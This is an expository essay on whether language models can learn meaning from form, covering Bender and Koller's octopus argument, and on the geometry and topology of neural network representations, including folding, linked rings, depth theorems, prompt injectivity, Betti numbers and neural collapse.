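A different objection applies to the inference that a model cannot learn meaning because it is trained on form. People write about the world, so the state of the world affects which words they use. Bender and Koller themselves say that what O learned reflects the intents of A and B.

Suppose it rains on half the days on A's island. A mentions shelter on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry days, and mud on 60% of wet days and 10% of dry days, and only the weather connects the two words. Overall, A mentions mud on 35% of days. Once A has mentioned shelter, the probability that the day is wet is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, and the probability that A mentions mud rises to about 54%.

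O could learn this by counting how often the two words occur on the same day. But if dozens of words depended on the weather, it would be simpler to infer from the messages so far whether the day was wet or dry and predict the remaining words from that. Although it has never felt rain, O would then be tracking the weather as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear.

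A defender of the argument can reply that O has only learned to divide days into two kinds. Nothing in the messages connects either kind with water falling from the sky, just as nothing would let O pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. The reply seems right, but it concedes that O's internal states would have the structure of the weather and lack only the link to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the researcher Ellie Pavlick for the view that the question is ultimately empirical. She thinks researchers should study a model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding, the connection between words and the world, is supposed to provide.

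### Training on more than text

The premise that training data contain only form was a good description of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Bender and Koller tried in 2019. Many current chatbots also train on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system could conceivably learn meaning from photos paired with text, or from dialogues with signs of whether communication succeeded, to the extent that such data represent communicative intent.

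The Java example is the easiest to judge because "Climbing towards NLU" defines a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. If developers run the programs a model writes and reward the model when the outputs are correct, its training includes samples of that function.

Ordinary code files also contain such samples in unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that the human developer must first equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. This condition seems too strict. If a file applies a function called "add" to 3 and 5 and then states the expected result, a model that computes 8 has a lower loss than one that guesses, even if nobody has told it that the line is a test.

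For English, the extra data help less. Captioned photos connect the word "dog" with how dogs look, but not with what a speaker wants when mentioning one. A human rating does depend on what the person wanted, but it may reduce this to a single score, and the person may have liked a response only because it was fluent.

Salvaggio notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on the parrot metaphor in 2026. Mitchell distinguishes language models from the AI systems people build with them, and says the systems are not stochastic parrots. This agrees with the limits Bender and Koller set, but it also means the slogan doesn't automatically apply to the chatbots most people use.

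### What the argument predicts

Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and sampled five continuations. Four contained a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and one contained no number. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

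This prediction failed quickly. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was also trained only to predict text, but it could add two-digit numbers almost without error when the prompt included a few worked examples. This shows that lack of grounding is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. It doesn't prove that GPT-3 understood numbers in Bender and Koller's sense, since a system might add numerals correctly and still be unable to count coconuts.

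Bender and Koller were more careful about translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. It is consistent to say that it doesn't, but someone could say the same about every task that a model masters. Nothing a model did could then refute the claim that models lack understanding, and the claim would predict nothing about what they can do.

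Some sceptics argue that a model couldn't possibly capture some cognitive capacity because all it does is statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier work by Millière and Buckner, calls this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, brains couldn't do arithmetic because they only pass electrical and chemical signals between cells. The low-level description may be accurate, but showing that it rules out a capacity takes further argument. The same is true of the training objective, since learning to predict the next token may require learning other things.

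Bender and Koller's main argument is about information missing from the training data, not the kind of operations a network performs, so it doesn't commit this fallacy. Popular summaries can come closer to it. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender says that behind text from Gemini or ChatGPT there is no mind, only numbers. This is fair shorthand for the longer argument, but the fact that a computer works with numbers doesn't by itself settle whether a mind is there.

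### Bender's position in 2025 and 2026

Bender still holds that form is a language model's only input. In the lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) repeats the octopus argument and puts more weight on communication as something people do together. In one example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, but B denies saying so. Vocabulary and grammar explain what B's "yes" conventionally means, but A and B have to consider each other's purposes to decide what B has committed to and what A may reasonably conclude. Bender argues that readers do something similar with texts by distant authors, whose minds they have to imagine.

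On this view, adding a camera might help a system recognise coconuts, but it wouldn't make the system a partner in a conversation. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared language models to deafblind people to argue that no particular sense is necessary for having concepts. Bender rejects the comparison. She replies that he can't show that models have the inner lives and relationships that people have, and that the comparison demeans deafblind people. Her objection is about minds and relationships, so experiments on what a network represents can answer only part of it.

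Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. Unlike the 2020 argument about a sufficiently sensitive test, this claim can't be disproved by better models. For the same reason, it is little help in predicting whether a model will get a particular calculation right.

Much of Bender's recent writing is about the effects of describing machines as people. In WHYY's radio piece *Artificial voices sound like us*, she describes the parrot phrase as a vivid way of saying that these systems don't understand. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discusses how careless metaphors can hide harms and let people avoid responsibility. These concerns don't depend on how much structure a network has. For example, a hospital that blames its chatbot for bad advice is avoiding responsibility even if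 the chatbot contains an excellent model of human anatomy.

Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what needs proof. He advised naming it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding. The advice applies equally to geometric descriptions, since a researcher who labels a curve in a network "the calendar" still has to show that the network uses it as a calendar.

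### Meaning without structure, and structure without meaning

A system's words can refer to things without a sophisticated mechanism. The name "Paris" in an encyclopedia refers to Paris, although the book computes nothing. If a program printed random sentences from the encyclopedia, "Paris" would arguably still refer to the city.

A system can also have structure without reference. Suppose someone simulates the weather of an imaginary planet and generates millions of written reports about it. A network trained on the reports might develop an internal map with every city in the right position relative to the others, although none of the cities exists. A lack of reference is therefore not proof that a network has no map.

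Bender and Koller can accept that language models have rich internal structure. They cite evidence that networks capture grammatical relations and similarities of meaning, and say they look forward to more such findings. They deny only that this structure amounts to meaning, because it comes with no interpretation that ties it to the world and isn't enough, in their example, to build a coconut catapult. A finding that a language model arranges the months in a circle and uses the circle to work out dates would be compatible with the 2020 argument, but much harder to reconcile with the 2021 description of a model as stitching word sequences together haphazardly.

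## How layers stretch, fold and separate data

A network's layers produce its internal structure by moving points. This is easiest to see in a layer with two inputs and two outputs, which moves points in a plane. The layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the input point, W is a matrix (grid) of weights, b is the bias (a pair of added constants) and σ is the activation function, such as ReLU.

Multiplying by W rotates the plane, stretches or squeezes it along two perpendicular directions and rotates it again, sometimes with a reflection. If one of the stretch factors is 0, the matrix is called singular, and it flattens the plane onto a line. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) sends both (3, 0) and (1, 2) to (3, 3), so no later layer can separate them. Adding b then shifts every point by the same amount.

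The effect of the last step depends on the activation function. Tanh, an S-shaped function common in older networks, squeezes the number line into the interval between −1 and 1 but keeps numbers in order. In the plane, it bends straight lines into curves. ReLU leaves the upper right quarter of the plane unchanged, flattens the upper left quarter onto the vertical axis and the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis, and sends the lower left quarter to the origin.

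A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and it leaves a shape's topology unchanged. A fold lays one part of a space over another, as the absolute value does when it sends both −3 and 3 to 3. A collapse flattens a region to fewer dimensions or to a point, as ReLU does when it sends every negative number to 0.

Some authors use "folding" for collapse as well. In the forum post *Semantic Topological Spaces*, ReLU folds space because it sends unrelated parts of the input to the same place. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes the layers of a ReLU network as folding operators that collapse regions of the input space. A ReLU network can produce a true fold, but one ReLU unit cannot do it alone. (A unit computes one entry of a layer's output, and a layer's width is its number of units.)

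### A disc inside a ring

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah proved that a tanh layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix is invertible. Multiplying by the matrix, adding the bias and applying tanh each have a continuous inverse, so the layer has one, and so does any stack of such layers. The proof also works for some other activation functions that always increase, but not for ReLU.

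This limits what narrow networks can classify. Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 and another fills a ring around it, from radius 2 to radius 3. The final step of a classifier can only divide its input with a straight line, or with a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. The earlier layers therefore have to make the classes linearly separable, which means moving the points so that such a boundary can divide them.

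A homeomorphism of the plane can't make the disc and the ring separable by a line, because the disc stays inside the ring, and any line with the whole ring on one side has the disc on that side too. A singular matrix doesn't help either, because when it flattens the plane onto a line, the ring covers the disc. Olah concluded that a network needs a layer with at least three units to separate data like these, however many layers it has. His network with two hidden units reached about 80% accuracy on a similar disc and ring.

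A fold solves the problem within the plane. The map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|) lays all four quarters of the plane on top of one another. In the disc, |x| + |y| is at most √2, or about 1.41. In the ring, it is at least 2, because it is never less than the distance from the centre. So after the fold, the line x + y = 1.7 separates the classes. For example, the disc point (−0.6, 0.7) moves to (0.6, 0.7), where the coordinates add up to 1.3, and the ring point (0, −2.1) moves to (0, 2.1), where they add up to 2.1.

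With a skip connection, a ReLU layer can compute this fold exactly, because

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

If x is −3, the layer computes 2 ReLU(3) = 6, and the skip connection adds −3 to give 3. If x is 3, the layer computes 0, and the skip connection adds 3 to give 3.

Without a skip connection, one ReLU unit per coordinate can't compute |x|, because the output of a single unit can rise or fall as x increases but can't do both. Two units are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a plain ReLU network can build a fold out of two collapses. Folding both coordinates takes four units instead of two, and the next matrix has to add their outputs in pairs.

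Another solution uses the extra width to add a dimension. If every point gets a height of x² + y², the plane becomes a bowl. The disc then lies at heights up to 1 and the ring at heights of 4 or more, so a horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them.

A ReLU layer can't compute squares exactly, but three units can make a rougher bowl. Each unit has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two, and outputs how far a point lies in that direction, or 0 if the distance is negative. For a point at distance r from the centre, the three outputs add up to between 0.87r and r, so the total is at most 1 for the disc and at least 1.73 for the ring. When Olah gave his network a third hidden unit, it learned to separate the classes easily.

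### Why a narrow ReLU network can't separate linked rings

Olah's proof leaves out ReLU, which can change topology by merging separate pieces or filling holes. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) proves that ReLU still can't undo a link. Its main example is a pair of rings in three-dimensional space, joined like neighbouring links of a chain. The network has to classify each point by which ring it is on, and every layer has width 3.

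The proof uses the linking number, a whole number that counts how often one closed curve winds through another. It can be calculated from a drawing of both curves, with a direction of travel chosen along each. Each place where one curve passes over the other counts as +1 if the upper curve has to turn anticlockwise to line up with the lower one, and −1 if it has to turn clockwise. The linking number is half the sum of these values. For the two joined rings, both crossings have the same sign, so the linking number is 1 or −1. If one ring just lies on top of the other, the crossings have opposite signs and the linking number is 0.

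A plane can separate two curves only if their linking number is 0. If a plane lies between them, each curve can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. The linking number can't change while the curves move continuously and stay apart, because a whole number can't change gradually. It is 0 for two separate points, so it was 0 before the curves shrank.

Ren and Lim then examine what each operation in a layer does to linked rings:

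1. An invertible matrix can change the sign of the linking number but not its size, and the bias doesn't affect it.
2. To see what ReLU does, slide every point in a straight line from its old position to its new one. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, two points that differ in some coordinate stay in the same order along it until the very end of the slide, so they can't meet on the way. If points from different rings meet at the end, no later layer can tell them apart. If none do, the linking number is unchanged.
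3. A singular matrix flattens space along some direction. Suppose the flattened rings didn't touch. Then one of the original rings could slide along that direction without ever hitting the other, until a plane fitted between them. This is impossible for linked rings, so flattening must make them touch.

Each layer therefore either leaves the rings linked or makes them intersect, so adding more layers can't separate them. The argument works for any continuous activation function that is monotonic (never switches between rising and falling), and it extends to linked shapes in other dimensions. For the disc and ring, the linking number counts how many times the ring goes around a point in the disc, so a ReLU network of width 2 without skip connections can't separate them either.

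Folding avoids the obstacle in the second step because the absolute value reverses the order of negative numbers. Ren and Lim give an example in which one ring consists of the points (cos t, sin t, 0) and the other of the points (0, 1 + cos s, sin s). They replace y by |y|, then by 1 − y, and finally take the absolute values of all three coordinates. The quantity y + z − x is then at most 0 on the first ring and at least 1 on the second, so a plane separates them.

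Several components of common network designs can fold data. A skip connection produces the absolute value by the formula above. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, dips slightly below 0 before it rises, and a layer can shift and scale the data so that this dip acts as a fold. Attention can also fold data. In a simplified transformer without skip connections, Ren and Lim choose weights that make the output a smooth V-shaped function of one coordinate.

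One more dimension also suffices, but in this case the rings can stay linked in space. A ReLU network of width 4 can output a number near 1 for one ring and near 2 for the other without unlinking them.

A large language model has thousands of dimensions, skip connections and attention, so the theorem doesn't limit what the whole model can separate. The theorem is more relevant to narrow parts of a network, such as a layer that compresses its input to a few numbers.

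### How trained networks handled the rings

Ren and Lim tested the theorem on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings and held out a fifth of them to measure accuracy. They trained networks of width 3 from 30 random starts at each depth.

| Network | Depths in layers | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3 to 20 | 92.8% | 84.3% at 3 layers, 50.3% at 20 |
| GELU | 3 to 20 | 100% | about 90% at 3 to 12 layers, 52.8% at 20 |
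| ReLU with skip connections | 3 to 8 | 100% | 96.6% to 98.5% |

The theorem explains why some designs reached 100% and plain ReLU never did. The statistics of the training set can't explain this difference, because all the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data. The theorem doesn't explain why plain ReLU got worse with depth, because the limit applies equally at every depth. Ren and Lim attribute the decline to the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks. The average for GELU was also well below its best result, so many runs failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

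Measurements inside the best five-layer networks fit the proof. In the plain ReLU network, the smallest distance between the rings fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after the first layer, and to 0.00 after the second. In the GELU network and the one with skip connections, the linking number was already 0 after the first layer, and the rings were still apart. Later layers moved them further apart. Ren and Lim also trained a network of width 2 with skip connections on a disc and a ring. Its first block learned a correction close to 2 ReLU(−x), the fold from the worked example.

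The theorem rules out only a perfect score, so an accuracy of 92.8% does not contradict it. Olah expected a network that cannot fully separate the classes to stretch the tangled parts very thin and get only a few points wrong. This lowers accuracy less when the tangled region is a smaller share of the data. For a single pair of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network of width 5 reached 98.6%.

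With 50 such pairs, the best ReLU network reached 80.2%, compared with 84.8% for GELU. Skip connections were less reliable on these data. With ten pairs, the best ReLU network reached 85.4% with skip connections and 87.9% without them. Adding width was more reliable. In a similar test in seven dimensions, widening a plain ReLU network from 7 to 35 raised its average accuracy from 87.9% to 99.6%.

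The evidence from real images is much weaker. Ren and Lim used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to three. They then looked for linked loops in the resulting points. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of runs of their method, but between frogs and ships in only 18%. They also trained networks without skip connections to tell each pair apart. The best non-monotonic activation function beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, and by 0.1 on frogs and ships. The advantage disappeared when the networks had skip connections.

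These results agree with the theory, but Ren and Lim stress that they are only correlational. Deer look more like dogs than frogs look like ships, which could explain both the links and the harder classification task. Also, loops that are linked in a three-dimensional projection needn't be linked in the original space, because two separate loops can always be pulled apart in four or more dimensions.

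### What depth adds

Repeated folding gives deep networks a way to compute very intricate functions with few units. The standard example is the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. On this interval, two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

m(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

The map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a network can repeat the operation because the output again lies between 0 and 1. After two layers, the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 all map to 0.4.

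In a construction from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016), the graph of the network's output has two straight pieces after one layer, four after two and 2ᵏ after k. Ten layers with 20 units in total give 1,024 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so 1,024 pieces would take at least 1,023 units.

Telgarsky turns this into a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that computes a function no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. If k is 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. But the deep network also has 16,008 layers, far more than practical networks have, and its function is a sawtooth with an enormous number of teeth.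 The theorem proves that depth can be necessary, but not that ordinary data require it.

Folding also works with several inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes how the layers of a ReLU network can map many separate regions of the input space to the same place. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) gives an explicit construction. With two inputs, a layer of eight units can divide a square into 16 small squares, enlarge each one to full size and lay them all on top of one another. Three such layers overlay 4,096 small squares. Any boundary that later layers draw in the full square then appears in all 4,096, mirrored in some of them.

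A network can use these copies to give one class a region with many separate pieces and holes. Ergen and Grillo prove that the number of pieces and holes can grow exponentially with the number of units if the depth may also grow, but only polynomially if the depth is fixed. Two hidden layers can still produce as many pieces and holes as desired if they are wide enough.

These results concern the most complicated function a network could compute. Hanin and Rolnick studied how complicated the function typically is in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). An activation pattern records which ReLU units are on (have a positive output) or off for a given input. The network computes a linear function on each region where the pattern stays the same, so the number of regions is a measure of the function's complexity.

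Hanin and Rolnick proved that a network with random starting weights has, on average, far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. In their experiments, this was still true after training, even when the task was to memorise data. They also note earlier findings that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones.

The tent map helps explain the gap. If we halve both coefficients, the tent is only ½ high. Later layers then leave every value unchanged, because all the values lie on the side of the tent where the output equals the input, so the graph has two pieces at any depth. To double the number of pieces, a layer has to stretch the data across the next fold, and random weights have no particular tendency to do this at every layer.

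The number of regions is also a crude measure, since it doesn't depend on where they are. *The Space Between* (2025) cites evidence that regions are denser near the training data, so a network with relatively few regions may still have many near the data.

### How a model can fold space and keep prompts apart

A fold sends different points to the same place, but a language model almost always keeps different prompts distinct. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different activation vectors at their last token. This means the map from prompts to these vectors is injective. The proof covers standard transformers with smooth activation functions such as GELU, random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps.

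The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activation vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of volume zero, such as a curve in a plane. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights will separate them with probability 1. The proof also shows that a training step can't move a set of weights with positive volume into the set where the distance is zero.

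Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in real models. They compared the activation vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were equal. For two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and tried every possible next token after each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided. Their algorithm SIPIT reconstructs a prompt from the activation vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one produces the vector recorded there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token.

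The theorem is compatible with folding because prompts don't fill the representation space. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, whereas even a short line contains infinitely many points. The absolute value sends both −0.3 and 0.3 to 0.3, but if the only inputs are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all three outputs are different. A fold maps two prompts to the same point only if they lie exactly at mirror-image points, which almost surely doesn't happen with random weights. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes a network that is invertible for all possible inputs from one that is invertible for the inputs it actually receives.

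ReLU collapses a whole range of numbers to 0, so it can erase a difference between two prompts without any exact coincidence. This is why the theorem requires smooth activation functions. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested models with heavily rounded weights and found no collisions there either.

The result concerns the prompt, not the training text, so it doesn't support the claim that models work by recall. It also doesn't guarantee that different prompts end up far apart, and a difference that remains after every layer can still be too small to affect the next token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts tested was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

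## What happens to the shape of data in trained networks

Theorems about folding and linking establish what layers can do to a shape, but finding out what trained networks do requires measurement. This is awkward because researchers have only a finite number of activation vectors. As a shape, 5,000 points are just 5,000 separate pieces with no holes. Any statement about the shape of data is therefore an estimate of the shape the points came from.

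### Measuring the shape of a cloud of points

The Betti numbers of a shape count its connected pieces (β₀), holes like the one in a ring (β₁), enclosed cavities (β₂), and higher-dimensional holes. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1). The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), where the 2 counts two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube.

Researchers estimate these numbers with a method called persistent homology. They choose a distance ε, connect every pair of points that are at most ε apart, and fill in each triangle whose three corners are connected, then each tetrahedron, and so on. They count the pieces and holes in the resulting shape, then repeat the process with larger values of ε.

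For example, twelve points spaced like the hours on a clock face of radius 1 form twelve separate pieces while ε is below 0.52. At 0.52 neighbouring points connect, leaving one piece with one hole. The hole lasts until ε reaches 1.73, when triangles large enough to cover the centre appear. A hole that lasts over such a long range probably belongs to the underlying shape, whereas one that soon closes is more likely an accident of sampling.

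Betti numbers don't describe how shapes are positioned relative to one another. Two linked rings have the same Betti numbers as two rings on opposite sides of a room. Even simple shapes can be hard to separate. For example, if one class is a horseshoe and the other is a ball between its arms, both have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), but no plane separates them.

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the dimension of the underlying shape, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The TwoNN method estimates it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points lie evenly around a given point on a shape of dimension d. The amount of the shape within a distance r then grows as rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the distance r₂, so the probability that r₂ / r₁ exceeds some number μ is

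P(r₂ / r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

The median ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor (r₂) to its distance to its nearest neighbor (r₁) is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. In d dimensions, the average of ln(r₂ / r₁) is 1/d, so the reciprocal of the observed average estimates d.

This estimate cannot distinguish a loop from a piece of string, since both have dimension 1. Noise can also inflate it by making a thin curve look like a thick cloud at short distances. The participation ratio measures how many perpendicular directions a cloud spreads over. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th main direction. A circle has two equal variances, so its participation ratio is 2, although its intrinsic dimension is 1.

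Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary separates two labelled groups of points. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define it as 2/N*, where N* is roughly the number of random dimensions that must remain for a boundary to separate the groups. To calculate N*, they reverse the direction of every vector in one group and form the cone of all sums of the resulting vectors with non-negative weights. Then

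N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖²

where t is a random vector with independent, normally distributed entries, and Π(t) is the closest point to it in the cone. When the groups are easy to separate, the vectors point in similar directions after the reversal, so the cone is narrow, N* is small and the capacity is high. For 256 mutually perpendicular vectors, N* is 128 however we label them, which gives a capacity of about 0.016.

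The usual alternative is to train a probe. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, however, a flat boundary can almost always separate 256 points, even if their labels are random, so a probe's score means little unless the probe is also accurate on new points. Measuring capacity doesn't require training a probe, and it gives a graded result. But capacity describes only the sample at hand, and it can be low for groups that the next layer could easily separate by folding the space.

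### Betti numbers from layer to layer

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, used Betti numbers to follow whole classes of data through the layers of a network. They designed three artificial data sets, each with two classes:

- Nine small discs, and a larger disc with nine holes that contain them.
- Nine pairs of linked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class.
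- Nine nests, each consisting of a ball inside a hollow sphere inside a larger hollow sphere. The middle sphere belongs to one class, and the ball and the outer sphere to the other.

They trained networks of up to ten layers and 50 units per layer with tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with 0. They kept only networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points. The experiments included at least 30 networks of each design, nearly 1,300 in total, and more than 10,000 calculations of Betti numbers.

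In nearly all cases, each class ended up as one piece without holes. In a smaller example with five discs in a square and three units per layer, the number of separate pieces fell between the second and eighth layers from 5 to 4, then to 2, then to 1.

The Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose from one layer to the next. The loops in the linked rings lasted longest. (Narrow ReLU networks cannot unlink such rings, as Ren and Lim proved, but these networks had at least 15 units per layer, which gave them room to separate the rings.)

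In the networks Naitzat and colleagues trained, early layers mostly changed the data's geometry, and the topology changed mainly in later layers. When they used fewer layers, the early ones still changed the topology little, and the last ones made larger changes to it. They suggest that depth helps because a complicated shape takes many steps to simplify.

They then tested four real data sets: handwritten digits, radio signals from possible pulsars, measurements of banknotes, and electric currents in motors. These networks had ten layers of ten units and were 95% to 98% accurate. For the digits, they reduced each image from 784 numbers to 50 and trained the networks to tell zeros from all other digits. The table gives β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the zeros at the finest of three scales.

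| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the activation functions is the same as for the artificial data. But the ReLU network removed more than half of the total in its first layer, which fits poorly with the finding that early layers change mostly geometry. (Going from 50 numbers to ten in that layer may account for some of the drop.)

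The choice of scale matters even more. The input had a total of 6 at the middle scale and only 1 at the coarsest, where there was nothing left to simplify. For the artificial data, Naitzat and colleagues could choose the scale that gave the correct topology, but nobody knows the true topology of the set of handwritten zeros. They point out that researchers took many years to work out the topology of even three-by-three-pixel patches, and still dispute the result, a Klein bottle.

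The calculations are also slow. Training one of the networks on artificial data took at most ten minutes, while computing a single Betti number for a layer of 50 units could take half an hour. Naitzat and colleagues considered the calculations largely infeasible for many standard image collections. Their results therefore come from small networks that sort data into two classes almost perfectly, and applying these results to a large language model is speculative.

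### How tanh appears to change topology

A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix is a homeomorphism, so in exact arithmetic it can't change any Betti number. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the observed changes to rounding errors. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so beyond a certain input the computed value of tanh is exactly 1. In bfloat16, a short number format common in machine learning, this happens for inputs above about 3.5. The inputs 4 and 40 give the same output, so the computed function is no longer one-to-one and can change Betti numbers.

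Rounding of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because the Betti numbers fell faster with leaky ReLU than with tanh. Leaky ReLU is also a homeomorphism, since dividing its negative outputs by 0.2 recovers the inputs, but it never levels off as tanh does. The last layer can merge distinct points with any activation function because it reduces 15 or more numbers to two, but the Betti numbers had already fallen in earlier layers.

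The way Naitzat and colleagues measured distance may account for some of this. They linked each point to its 14 or 35 nearest neighbours, depending on the data set, and counted the steps between points, which makes layers with different numbers of units comparable. But if a layer stretches a disc until the points at its edge are closer to another disc than to most of their old neighbours, the method may link the two discs and count them as one piece, although no two points have met. Part of the measured change in topology could therefore be a change in geometry.

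Naitzat and colleagues also propose that ReLU works better than tanh in practice because it changes topology faster. The usual explanation is that with tanh the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. They object that ReLU and leaky ReLU both avoid this problem and still simplify data at different speeds. Even if they do, a network that simplifies data faster isn't necessarily more accurate. All the networks they compared on artificial data had nearly perfect accuracy, so the comparison can't link speed to accuracy.

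### Mechanism or by-product

Naitzat and colleagues conclude that networks operate by changing topology. Alternatively, any thoroughly trained classifier might end up with simple classes, however it gets there.

Papyan, Han and Donoho described such an end state in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They kept training image classifiers that had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the layer just before the final scores, the activation vectors of each class drew together around their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with the widest equal angles possible between them. With C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), so two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart and ten are about 96 degrees apart.

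The training objective makes this outcome plausible. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss never reaches 0, so training keeps raising q even when every answer is already right. If one position gives the lowest loss for a class, all of that class's vectors tend to move there.

A single point has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), so a class that has nearly shrunk to a point will appear as one piece without holes, whatever its shape at the input. Naitzat and colleagues trained their networks until the outputs were close to 0 or 1, so the minimal Betti numbers in the last layer are roughly what we would expect from neural collapse. They are weak evidence that the network solved the task by changing the data's topology.

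Still, a network could classify the data perfectly without simplifying the shape of each class. It could move all nine discs to one side of a line and leave them as nine separate pieces, because perfect accuracy only requires the classes to be separable.

Evidence for a mechanism has to come from how the data's shape changes through the middle layers, and preferably from experiments that alter those changes. Ren and Lim came closer to this when they compared narrow networks that could fold data with ones that could not. For wider networks, the Betti numbers describe how the shape changes from layer to layer but don't show that it had to change that way. Naitzat and colleagues say they did not investigate how a ReLU network carries out the changes.

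### Shape in language models

A language model can be treated as a classifier with one class for each possible next token, but it can't reach full neural collapse. After "a cup of", the next token may be "tea" in one text and "coffee" in another, so the same activation vector would have to belong to two classes. The regular arrangement of C class averages also needs C − 1 dimensions, which is 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and activation vectors typically have only a few thousand.

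In *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activation vectors in image classifiers tends to rise in the early layers and then fall towards the output. The fall makes sense if each class is contracting.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that activation vectors in five language models go through a phase of high dimension in the middle layers. The vectors first became useful for other language tasks there, and models that entered the phase at an earlier layer predicted text better. The dimension may fall afterwards because the last layers keep only the information that helps predict the next token, but measuring dimension at each layer can't confirm this.

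Intrinsic dimension also has practical uses that don't depend on knowing what the dimensions represent. *The Better Lesson?* describes how Rieck's group estimated the dimension separately around each token's vector during training. These estimates let them predict when further training would be wasteful, detect when a model was starting to memorise its data, and identify data it had not been trained on.

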